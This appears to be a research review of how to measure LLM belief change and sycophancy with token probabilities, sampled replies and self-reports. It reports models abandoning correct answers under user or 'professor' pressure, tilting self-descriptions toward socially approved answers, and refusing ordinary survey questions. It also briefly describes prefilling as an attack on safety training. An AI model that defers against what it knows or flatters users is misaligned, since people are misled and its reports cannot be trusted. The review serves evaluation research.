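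For answers on a scale, Nguyen and colleagues use an ordinal score that weights each shift in probability by its distance along the scale. With film ratings from 0 to 9, probability moved from rating a to rating b is weighted by |a − b| ÷ 9. Suppose the target is 9, and a review moves all of a model's probability from 2 to 4. The basic score is 0, because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed, while the ordinal score is 2/9, or about 0.22.

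When the target is the top of the scale, the ordinal score is the rise in the average rating divided by nine. It therefore misses changes in spread. A model that goes from certainty in a rating of 5 to an even split between 1 and 9 scores zero, though its opinion of the film has changed. The published formula also gives zero weight to moving probability from tokens that aren't ratings. As written, it would count a review as a complete success if the review made the model begin its reply with "I" instead of a digit, so it is worth checking how much probability stays on the rating tokens.

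The idea can be extended to answers in words by defining the distance between two answers as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on the senses of "run". Without context, Qwen2.5 7B put 93% of its probability on "moving fast on foot". Sentences that clearly used another sense scored lower if that sense was close in meaning to the first, because the probability moved a shorter distance. The score's accuracy depends on how well the embeddings capture similarity in meaning.

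Scores like these can detect effects that don't appear in written answers. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and moved the negative one through all ten positions. The negative review lowered the ordinal score more at the beginning or end than in the middle, at all four model sizes tested. The models' written ratings didn't show this pattern.

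### Firmness, push and flip

Neither score separates the strength of the message from the strength of the answer it had to overcome. Yao and colleagues, and De Marez and colleagues independently, do this by working in log-odds:

firmness = log p(own answer | question) − log p(suggested answer | question)

push = firmness − the same difference after the message

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top answer, which requires the push to be at least as large as the firmness. Yao and colleagues call firmness the "gap". De Marez and colleagues, who study only questions the model gets right, call it the "truth margin".

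| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own and suggested answer, before | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Own and suggested answer, after | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.72 |
| Firmness | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Push | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Lead left over | 0.41 | −0.94 |
| Flip | no | yes |
| KL score | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Basic targeted score | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The message moves the model by the same amount on both items, but only the second answer flips, because the model was less confident in it to begin with. A flip rate would count item 1 as complete resistance, even though the message cut the model's lead by four-fifths.

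The targeted score is larger for item 2 because the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. If a model starts at 0.999, lowering its log-odds by 1.79 reduces the probability only to 0.994, giving a basic targeted score of 0.005. Huang and Cai give this as their reason for comparing questions in log-odds. In probabilities, a message appears to have hardly any effect when the model is nearly certain, even if the message was no weaker there.

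Push also misses some changes because it compares only the model's own answer and the suggested one. If the model's own answer falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the suggested one from 0.30 to 0.15, and a third rises from 0.10 to 0.55, the push is zero although the model has changed its answer. Yao and colleagues found such cases rare and treated them as background drift. If a user says only "Are you sure?", push can't be calculated because there is no suggested answer. The researcher has to measure how often the model abandons its answer instead.

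Firmness only partly captures how easily a belief moves. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used a probe to estimate how probable 12 models took various statements to be, alone and in combination with other statements. In 83.3% of model-subject pairs, among statements with similar probabilities, those whose probability held up less well in combination moved more, on average, under repeated challenge.

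### Thirteen checkpoints

Yao and colleagues used 13 checkpoints (saved versions of models) to study which stage of training makes models sycophantic. The checkpoints came from five families of models with seven or eight billion parameters: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each family has a base model and at least one version with later training. OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 also have intermediate versions saved after instruction tuning and after preference training.

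The researchers took questions from four multiple-choice sets. The largest was MMLU, from which they drew 20 questions in each of 57 subjects. They wrote 40 kinds of sentence that name an option as the answer, varying who makes the claim, how reliable that person is and how strongly they state it. The sentences range from "I think the answer might be B" to a professor's insistence that it is B. Each sentence named the correct answer in one prompt and a wrong one in another, which made 81 prompts per question, including one with no added sentence. The wrong answer for each question was the same across all sentences and checkpoints, and every sentence had two wordings.

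The main results come from questions that the model answered correctly without help, each paired with a sentence naming the wrong answer. Yao and colleagues sorted these questions into five equal groups by the firmness of the model's answer, so that they could compare sentences and checkpoints on answers of similar firmness.

They also let the models continue writing after each reading. The written letter matched the reading in at least 98.5% of cases, except in the Mistral and Qwen2.5 base models and a few Llama 3.1 results. The Llama 3.1 results were only slightly lower, mostly because of ties between letters. The worst result was 89.3%, for base Mistral on MMLU in chat format, and nearly all of that shortfall came from replies that contained no letter. This is good evidence that the readings predict short answers, but it doesn't show that a model would reach the same conclusion if it wrote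 a longer reply or reasoned first.

When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", the resulting shift toward B differed by at most a factor of two or three between the least firmly held answers (those with the smallest leads) and the most firmly held. The leads themselves varied much more, so answers with larger leads flipped far less often. A checkpoint's overall flip rate therefore mostly reflected the size of its leads. Later training had increased those leads severalfold, and the trained checkpoints flipped less often than their base models even though the claim shifted them no less.

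The base models already gave some speakers more weight than others. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and found that the base model and its released descendant gave the same order in 196 of 200 cases. A user who insisted had more effect than one who hedged but, less intuitively, a professor who "insisted" had less effect than one who "said".

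Naming an option accounted for much of the shift toward it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. In base models, an endorsement from the unreliable stranger added almost nothing to the effect of naming the option, while one from a professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, an endorsement from the professor or the user added two to four units. In the Llama 3.1 models, it added roughly as much as in their base model.

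The pattern was different when the user objected after an answer, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their correct answers. They abandoned hardly any in the firmest of the five groups and at most 20% in the others, except that Qwen2.5's base model exceeded 20% in its two least firm groups. These results exclude OLMo-2's base model, which stopped answering with a letter. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Preference training did not always increase the share of answers abandoned, since Tülu-3's share peaked after instruction tuning and fell with preference training, whereas OLMo-2's rose at each stage.

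Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. The models with later training adopted the wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they knew when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. For most of these models, firmer answers were not much less likely to flip, and every version of OLMo-2 after the base model flipped on all of its firmest answers. The exception was Qwen2.5's released model, which flipped on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

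When flip rates don't vary with firmness, Yao and colleagues call this compliance, reasoning that a response to evidence would depend on how sure the model had been. That is plausible, but flip rates near 100% are weak support for it, because any push large enough to overcome even the firmest answers would produce them, whatever its cause. For this part of the experiment, the paper reports whether answers flipped but not how large the push was. It also sorts the answers by their firmness before the conversation, not after the model has committed itself. Intermediate flip rates that stay steady across firmness levels are stronger evidence. Llama 3.1's base model, for instance, flipped on about half of its answers at every level of firmness, though a base model can't have learned compliance from later training.

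Two checks suggest that the results don't depend on the chat format or on the models being small. Putting the base models into a chat template changed their typical firmness by less than half a unit of log-odds, except in Llama 3.1, where firmness fell by up to 1.3. Larger models were not much firmer unless they had also received later training. On MMLU, in the plain format, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a typical lead of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the released 8-billion-parameter model. The push also didn't shrink as models got larger.

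### Why flip rates gave contradictory accounts

Earlier studies traced sycophancy to different stages of training. According to Yao and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions. But a blogger who reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 found little or no sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy to preference training, because people often prefer responses that agree with them.

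Some of this disagreement can arise from the arithmetic alone. Suppose later training triples every lead but leaves every push at 1.79. Item 2's lead rises from 0.85 to 2.54, so its answer no longer flips. The researcher sees a lower flip rate and reports that the model is less sycophantic, although the user's opinion still produces the same push. A larger lead would also make the model just as resistant to a correct objection when its answer is wrong.

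De Marez and colleagues studied 56 open models, comparing base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same size on questions that both got right. Their prompts endorsed a wrong answer in eight ways. Instruction tuning raised the correct answer's typical lead by 10.75 units of log-odds. The tuned models switched to the wrong answer less often (16.3% of the time, against 23.3% for the base models), even though the endorsements shifted their log-odds about 2.7 units further.

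This last figure makes pushes hard to compare between models. The tuned models' leads were spread over a range nearly four times as wide, so a shift that is large in log-odds may be unremarkable for them. When De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by the spread of the model's own leads, the difference in push became too small to distinguish from zero. The rescaled push is a fairer way to compare how easily models are influenced, but the raw push is still the right one for predicting flips, since flips depend on raw log-odds.

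Flip rates can also miss real changes, because they depend only on answers close to flipping. When the prompt offered a bribe for the wrong answer, instruction tuning raised the correct answer's typical lead by as much as before but hardly changed the flip rate, because it prevented 327 flips but caused 301 others. After the same pressure, larger base models favoured the truth more strongly than smaller ones in 81% of comparisons, yet their flip rates showed no clear trend with size.

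The findings also conflict because researchers measured different behaviours. Perez and colleagues put an opinion in the prompt, while others objected to an answer the model had already given. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the model's responses to these two kinds of pressure can have separate origins. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar split among eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though they applied all their pressure after the model had answered. They subtracted the changes that occurred without the user's line. GPT-5 mini reversed its moral verdicts 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten of the models, the rankings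 on the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01.

Huang and Zhang sampled replies instead of reading logits, so they estimated how firmly the model held each answer by asking each question 21 times and counting how often the replies agreed. A confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where the answers were fairly evenly split than where all 21 agreed. Counting is a crude measure for firmly held answers, because 21 identical replies are still compatible with a 13% chance of the other answer. The method therefore can't distinguish a logit lead of 2 from one of 10.

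Yao and colleagues' account of where the two behaviours begin may not hold for every model. Huang and Cai followed 30 lineages from early pre-training to a released model. In most of them, both deference to a stated opinion and the abandonment of an earlier verdict were present before the later training began. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion caused 24 percentage points more reversals than the neutral line, and this gap jumped to 59 points soon after the developers added instruction-like data to the last part of pre-training. In Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, the gap stayed low until instruction tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points.

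Several differences between the studies could explain this. Huang and Cai planted the first verdict, used moral scenarios and included newer models. Their main measure of abandonment uses an opinion that names the other verdict, and some base models gave way to such opinions even in Yao and colleagues' experiment. A "base model" may also have learned to act like an assistant already if its pre-training included examples of assistants answering people.

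Averages can also hide large differences between individual questions. In one of Huang and Cai's scenarios, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. When the user gave an opposing opinion, the probability that Hermes 3 would reverse its planted verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94, a shift of about 4.7 in log-odds. Meta's own model, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, was more likely to reverse the verdict to begin with, but its probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60, a shift of about 0.4.

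## When do token probabilities misrepresent what a model would say?

An answer-slot reading matches what a model would say only if the model would give its answer in the next token. The tightly worded prompts in Yao and colleagues' study nearly always met that condition, but many other prompts don't. Even when a prompt does, the reading depends on the order of the options, how the researcher scores longer answers, and whether the model has reasoned yet. Some of these errors cancel out when researchers compare readings from before and after an argument, but others can be mistaken for persuasion.

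### Replies that begin with something else

Two studies measured this mismatch in 2024. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply, which they identified with a trained classifier. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for Llama 2 70B.

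They also tested the models on MMLU and told them to give only a single letter. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the same instruction and added Google's Gemma 7B, which did worst.

| Model | Reading and written answer differ | Accuracy of reading | Accuracy of written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
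| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Often the mismatch arose simply because the model's reply didn't start with its answer. Chat models often open with "Sure!", and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving its letter. Measuring probabilities at a later token instead of the first made the results only slightly more stable.

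Refusals are a more serious problem. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. The answer letters still have probabilities when a model refuses, so a researcher who reads them will record an answer that the model would have refused to give. Studies of persuasion often use moral and political questions, the kind models are most likely to refuse.

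An example in the prompt can also distort the first-token reading. When the prompt showed a sample question followed by "Answer: C", the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction and no example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

### What normalising hides

These models are now old, and the mismatch shrank as models got better at following instructions, but it hadn't gone away by 2025. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token, out of its whole vocabulary, was an option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions and 2.4% of those in SciQ, a science question set.

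Normalising over the answer letters conceals how little probability they had, because the normalised values always sum to 1. The most probable letter was still the correct one on 63.1% of the MMLU questions and 97.1% of the SciQ questions, so the order of the letters was informative even though the model was about to write something else. With Gemma 2 9B, the same procedure got only 31.8% of the SciQ questions right, although the model evidently had the knowledge to answer them. A researcher can't tell from the normalised probabilities alone whether the order is informative. The probability of "A" can also include replies that use it as an ordinary word, such as "A possible answer could be C".

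Cappelletti and colleagues recommend prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. When the reply began with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the top token for Llama 3.1 8B was a letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on SciQ rose to 98.3%. The same prefill worked less well for Microsoft's Phi-4, whose top token was a letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions.

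Prefilling comes from attacks on safety training, in which starting a model's response with "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets it to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. If a model would have refused, prefilling therefore measures which answer it would give if forced to answer. This may be useful to know, but it differs from what the model would say without the prefill.

Lost probability matters most when the user's argument changes how much is lost. In the earlier example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, which normalise to 0.90 and 0.10. Suppose the user then makes a heated argument for "No", after which "Yes" has 0.045, "No" has 0.005, and the remaining 0.95 is on "I", as in "I'd rather not take sides". The normalised probabilities are unchanged and the push is zero, even though the model would now usually decline to take a side instead of answering "Yes". Reporting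 the total probability of the permitted answers alongside the log-odds, before and after the message, would reveal this change.

### Order and labels

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open checkpoints on 12 sets of questions, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position. In one example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose A in all four orders, whether A was "heat", the correct answer, or "electrical", "solar" or "light". In the three orders where A was wrong, "heat" got a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and option A got the rest. A researcher who used only the original order, where A was "heat", would conclude that the model knew the answer.

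On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the correct answer. The answers that changed when the options were reordered mostly had a small gap between the two most probable letters, and this gap distinguished them from stable answers with a median AUROC of 0.85. Models are also most easily argued out of answers with small gaps, so order effects and persuasion tend to affect the same questions.

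A fixed preference for some letters distorts firmness but not push. If the preference adds a constant to each letter's logit, then

firmness = lead due to content + (preference for own answer's letter − preference for suggested answer's letter)

and the bracket drops out when the researcher subtracts the reading after the message from the one before. Suppose that the content gives the model's answer a lead of 1.5 and that standing at A is worth 1. The firmness is 2.5 if the model's own answer is at A and 0.5 if the suggested answer is. A message with a push of 1.79 flips the answer in the second case but not in the first. Flip rates therefore need several orders even if push does not. Real preferences may not be this tidy, since a message such as "I think the answer is B" could change the pull of the letter B itself.

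Ok and colleagues compared two remedies. The first estimates the model's preference for each letter on a few questions and divides the answer probabilities by it. The second asks every question again with the options reversed, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. The first narrowed the 16.7-point range to 9.6 points, the second to 8.2, and the two combined to 5.3. Only the second made answers much less likely to change with the order of the options, reducing such changes by about a third. About two in five of the answers it stabilised were wrong.

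The order of the options also affects written answers. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B chose the same survey option over 20 times more often when it was listed last than when it was listed first. Reversing the options left 8% of that model's responses fully unchanged, compared with 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Look at the Text*, written answers were much steadier than first-token readings for Gemma and Llama 2, but no steadier for Mistral 7B, whose first-token readings mostly matched its written answers.

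The probability of an answer label can also depend on whether the label is read with a leading space, because "A" and " A" are different tokens in many models. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that reading one instead of the other could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

### Scoring a whole answer

Researchers can score a complete answer such as "A. Strongly agree", rather than just its letter, by its sequence perplexity, which is one divided by its sequence likelihood. A lower perplexity means a more probable answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a finding that this is the most robust way to probe a model's values.

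Shen and colleagues put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They varied the prompt's wording, reversed the options and relabelled them, then compared how much the answers changed when measured by first-token probabilities, sequence perplexity and a count of ten sampled replies. Sequence perplexity changed least on average. When the wording varied, its overall distribution of answers moved less for every model, but its top answer was steadier only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral.

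Some of that stability may come from how the scores are calculated. Once a model has written "A. Strongly", it can copy "agree" from the prompt with near certainty, and averaging in such near-certain tokens pulls the options' scores together. Suppose two letters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and four certain tokens follow each. The sequence likelihoods are 0.9^(1/5) = 0.98 and 0.1^(1/5) = 0.63, which normalise to 0.61 and 0.39. If the letters swapped probabilities, the first option's score would fall by only 0.22, although the probability of its letter would fall by 0.80. In log-odds, the method divides the gap between the options, and any change in that gap, by five.

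Length can even change which option scores highest. If an option whose letter has a probability of 0.3 runs to ten tokens, and one with 0.7 runs to two, the longer option scores higher, at 0.89 to 0.84. It would probably still score higher however the researcher reworded the prompt, and that would count as robustness. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust but uninformative. Their results are a good reason to check several scoring methods, but a weak reason to prefer perplexity as a measure of belief change.

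### The text before the answer

The sequence likelihood of an answer also depends on the prompt before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect by keeping the answers fixed. Five open models answered questions from four datasets, giving a short guess and a stated probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then calculated the sequence likelihood of each guess in different contexts, including after the question alone and after the prompt that had produced the guess.

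The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, and the ranking of the answers changed too. The score's average AUROC for identifying correct answers was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while verbalised confidence stayed at 0.702. So on average, verbalised confidence was the better measure after the bare question and the worse one after the original prompt, although the answers and the verbalised confidence were the same in both. The better measure clearly changed with the context in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

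Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. This is probably the preamble problem again. A chat model that receives a bare question tends to reply in a sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable whether or not it matches the model's belief.

A before-and-after comparison can have the same error. If a researcher takes the first reading after a question alone and the second in a conversation that has asked for short answers, the score can rise severalfold without any persuasion. Both readings should use the same instruction and the same starting point for the answer.

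### Methods judged by human surveys

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on a much larger scale and with a different goal. They gave ten open models descriptions of real survey participants in the United States and Germany and had the models predict each person's answers, mostly about how they had voted. They then scored the 32 million simulated responses against the participants' actual answers.

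First-token readings did poorly, especially with small models. The best method overall restricted the model to a short structured reply containing one of the permitted options. On a survey about the 2017 German election, it beat the first-token reading by 0.24 on the F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1. Having the model write freely first didn't improve on this.

That ranking doesn't directly apply to belief change. Predicting a Bavarian pensioner's vote tests what a model has learned about Bavarian pensioners, and the method that best extracts this information may not be the best way to measure what the model would say when answering for itself.

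However, Ahnert and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on the human answers. They checked whether each method gave the same response when they reversed the order of the options or replaced their text with letters. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 for first-token readings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.74 for the structured reply and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Prefilling "My answer is" raised the first-token figure only to 0.32, so getting a model to answer immediately doesn't make its first-token readings consistent.

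### Before, during and after reasoning

Models that reason before they answer pose a different problem because they have no single answer slot, and the answer they would give immediately can differ greatly from the one they reach by reasoning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 6,000 questions, half of them factual or mathematical and half on topics such as everyday moral dilemmas. The study added a suggestion from the user or from "a Stanford professor", and asked each model either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. The table shows how often the models adopted the professor's wrong answer on factual and mathematical questions that they got right without the suggestion.

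| Model | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

A direct answer would overstate the professor's influence fourfold for Qwen2.5 and understate it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so no standard correction can turn one figure into the other.

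Feng and colleagues also followed the preference through the reasoning in the three open models. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured, at each point,

lead = logit of the answer given without the suggestion − logit of the suggested answer

They used the Tuned Lens, which translates the activity of a model's intermediate layers into predictions about the next token. These predictions already favoured the suggestion before the models had written anything, though less so if the prompt had told the models to reason.

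When the model followed the suggestion only without reasoning, the lead moved from the suggested answer back to the original one as it reasoned. When it followed the suggestion only with reasoning, the lead moved from the original answer to the suggested one. When it followed the suggestion in both conditions, its preference for the suggested answer grew as it reasoned. When it resisted in both, the lead stayed fairly stable.

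The first two patterns are less informative than they look. The researchers sorted the cases by the model's final answers with and without reasoning, so the lead was almost certain to switch from one answer to the other. The growing preference in the third group is better evidence that reasoning can strengthen deference, because the model only had to defer both times for a case to be included. The patterns are also averages, and a smooth average can result from sudden switches that happen at different points in individual cases.

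Reading a model's reasoning can't replace these measurements. When reasoning kept the model from following a misleading suggestion, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the suggestion or discuss the suggested answer more than the others, according to GPT-4o's labels.

Measuring token probabilities in the middle of reasoning also brings back the problem of lost probability. Partway through a sentence, the next token is almost never an option letter, so the letters' logits may partly reflect which of them would fit the sentence. Sampling complete continuations from each point, as in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, avoids this but takes much more compute. For most questions about persuasion, it is enough to run the whole reasoning many times both with and without the argument and compare the final answers.

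### When the probabilities aren't available

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits, but companies that sell online access to a model decide what to reveal. Ahnert and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, and Didenko and colleagues wrote in 2026 that commercial services rarely expose the probabilities of the options.

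A list of the 20 most likely tokens can still give a lower bound on firmness when the suggested answer isn't on it. If the model's own answer has a probability of 0.95 and the twentieth token has 0.0001, the firmness of that answer is at least log(0.95 ÷ 0.0001), or about 9.2. This shows that the answer is very firm, but a lower bound isn't enough to calculate a push.

When researchers can't get token probabilities, they can sample replies and count the answers. This is less precise, but it also records the refusals, preambles and reasoning that a first-token reading misses. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that how closely models seemed to match human values depended significantly on whether they answered directly or reasoned first, and on whether their tokens were sampled or always the most probable ones. He recommends reasoning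 prompts and dozens of samples.

Single replies can mislead because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Ok and colleagues asked three closed OpenAI models the same multiple-choice questions twice in the same order, allowing only a one-letter reply. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 6.2% and GPT-6 Luna on 16.8%. If a study asked GPT-6 Luna each question once before and once after an argument, about a sixth of its answers could therefore change even if the argument had no effect.

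The sampling temperature also affects how often a model gives each answer. Software divides the logits by this number before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 makes probable answers even more probable. Shen and colleagues calculate that five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will miss an option with a true probability of 10% about 81% of the time. At a temperature of 1 the figure would be 59%, and the counts would at least estimate the true probabilities. Replies can vary even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to give the same reply every time. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which one large open model produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs at that setting.

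Small shifts take a lot of samples to detect. With 100 replies before an argument and 100 after it, a fall from 70% to 60% is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 400 before and 400 after, the same fall is about three standard errors. It also makes sense to spread the replies over several orders of the options, since repeating one order only gives a more precise estimate of an answer that may depend on that order.

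## What distorts a model's reports about its own beliefs?

Counting sampled replies shows which answer a model tends to give. Researchers often want to know more, so they ask the model how sure it is, whether it has changed its mind, or why. The value of its report depends on how much access the model has to its own state. Even a model with good access could adjust its report to suit the question or the person asking.

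### Can a model report its own probabilities?

This argument began in linguistics. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) describes two ways to check whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. One is to give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other is to quote those words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

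Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models from Google's Flan-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 families. The direct probabilities were nearly always at least as accurate as the answers to questions. The two methods agreed less when the task was less like predicting the next word, such as judging whether a sentence is good English. A wrong answer to a question about language is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare this to testing young children, who may fail because they don't understand what the experimenter is asking. They found that harder ways of testing the same ability lowered the scores of small models and models with little training the most.

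None of this shows whether a model knows anything special about itself. If it answers that "are" comes next, it may be consulting its own prediction, or it may simply know English, as any other model would. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate these possibilities. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they calculated

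direct preference = log p(sentence 1) − log p(sentence 2)

reported preference = log p("1" | question) − log p("2" | question)

where the question asks which sentence is better English, and the second figure is an average over both orders of the sentences. They then checked how well each model's reported preferences matched its own direct preferences and those of every other model.

A model's reports can match its own direct preferences better than another model's even without self-access, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Suppose model A's reports correlate at 0.20 with its own direct preferences and at 0.12 with those of a very different model. If they also correlate at 0.20 with those of a twin, trained in the same way from a different random starting point, A's reports contain nothing specific to A. Song and colleagues included such twins among the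 21 open models and adjusted statistically for how similar each pair of models was.

After that adjustment, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. The match was also poor, with correlations never above 0.25. A second experiment gave the same result for predicting words, even in random sequences, where knowing English helps little.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result can't rule out introspection in other settings, such as larger closed models. They tested only linguistic knowledge, so extending the result to beliefs about medicine or politics requires caution. Their "reported preference" is itself an answer-slot reading, so the study doesn't show that such readings differ from written answers. The result matters more for questions that a model can answer only through introspection, such as how likely it is to say yes.

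### Signs of self-knowledge

Other experiments give more support to models' self-reports. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than other models trained on the same facts could. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, and that the effect needed special training.

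*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives more weight to a study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which it considers the most carefully controlled positive result. Models reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute when making choices, and their reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 in subjects the training hadn't covered, so models can evidently learn to report on themselves more accurately.

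*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests self-reports using concept injection. While a model is running, the researchers add the internal activity that represents a concept, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they caused the state, they can check whether the report depends on it. Models sometimes reported the injected concept accurately, but not consistently.

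A model can also report correctly on itself by inferring the answer from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Later work found that the report depended on the sentence's style rather than the actual setting, so any reader could have made the same guess. Similarly, a model that writes "your argument has made me less sure" may be inferring this from the conversation, as an outsider would.

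*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems fair. A model's report may contain some information about its probabilities, but it would be rash to treat the report as a direct reading of them.

### Answers that people approve of

Models, like people, tend to describe themselves in socially desirable ways. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) varied how many personality questions a model received. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, both very large effects.

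Sociologists reduce this bias in people by asking them to judge described cases that differ in many details at once, which makes the study's purpose less obvious. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) gave four such surveys to people and to eleven open models. In one survey, respondents played a landlord and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men whose other details were the same. Four of the six instruction-tuned models rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than men, and the other two rated both groups practically the same.

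Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approving answers that the models learned after pre-training. To check whether the models were instead free of prejudice, they ran two less explicit tests. When a text didn't contain the answer to a question, the models tended to guess in line with stereotypes, especially about age. When the models continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, they wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans.

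The explanation is plausible, and it fits the 70-billion-parameter Llama model well, which moved from −0.18 for trans women before tuning to +0.05 afterwards. But Mistral's base model already favoured trans women by 0.17, and four of the six tuned models showed hardly any bias about gender identity on the question test. The tests cover different groups and tasks, so they can't show that a model was hiding a particular prejudice in the landlord survey.

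A constant social desirability bias cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, as does a fixed preference for an option's letter. But the bias may change when the argument itself raises a sensitive subject. For example, if a user argues that landlords should be free to turn away trans applicants, and the model then reports stronger support for equal treatment, the argument may have only increased the bias without changing the model's belief.

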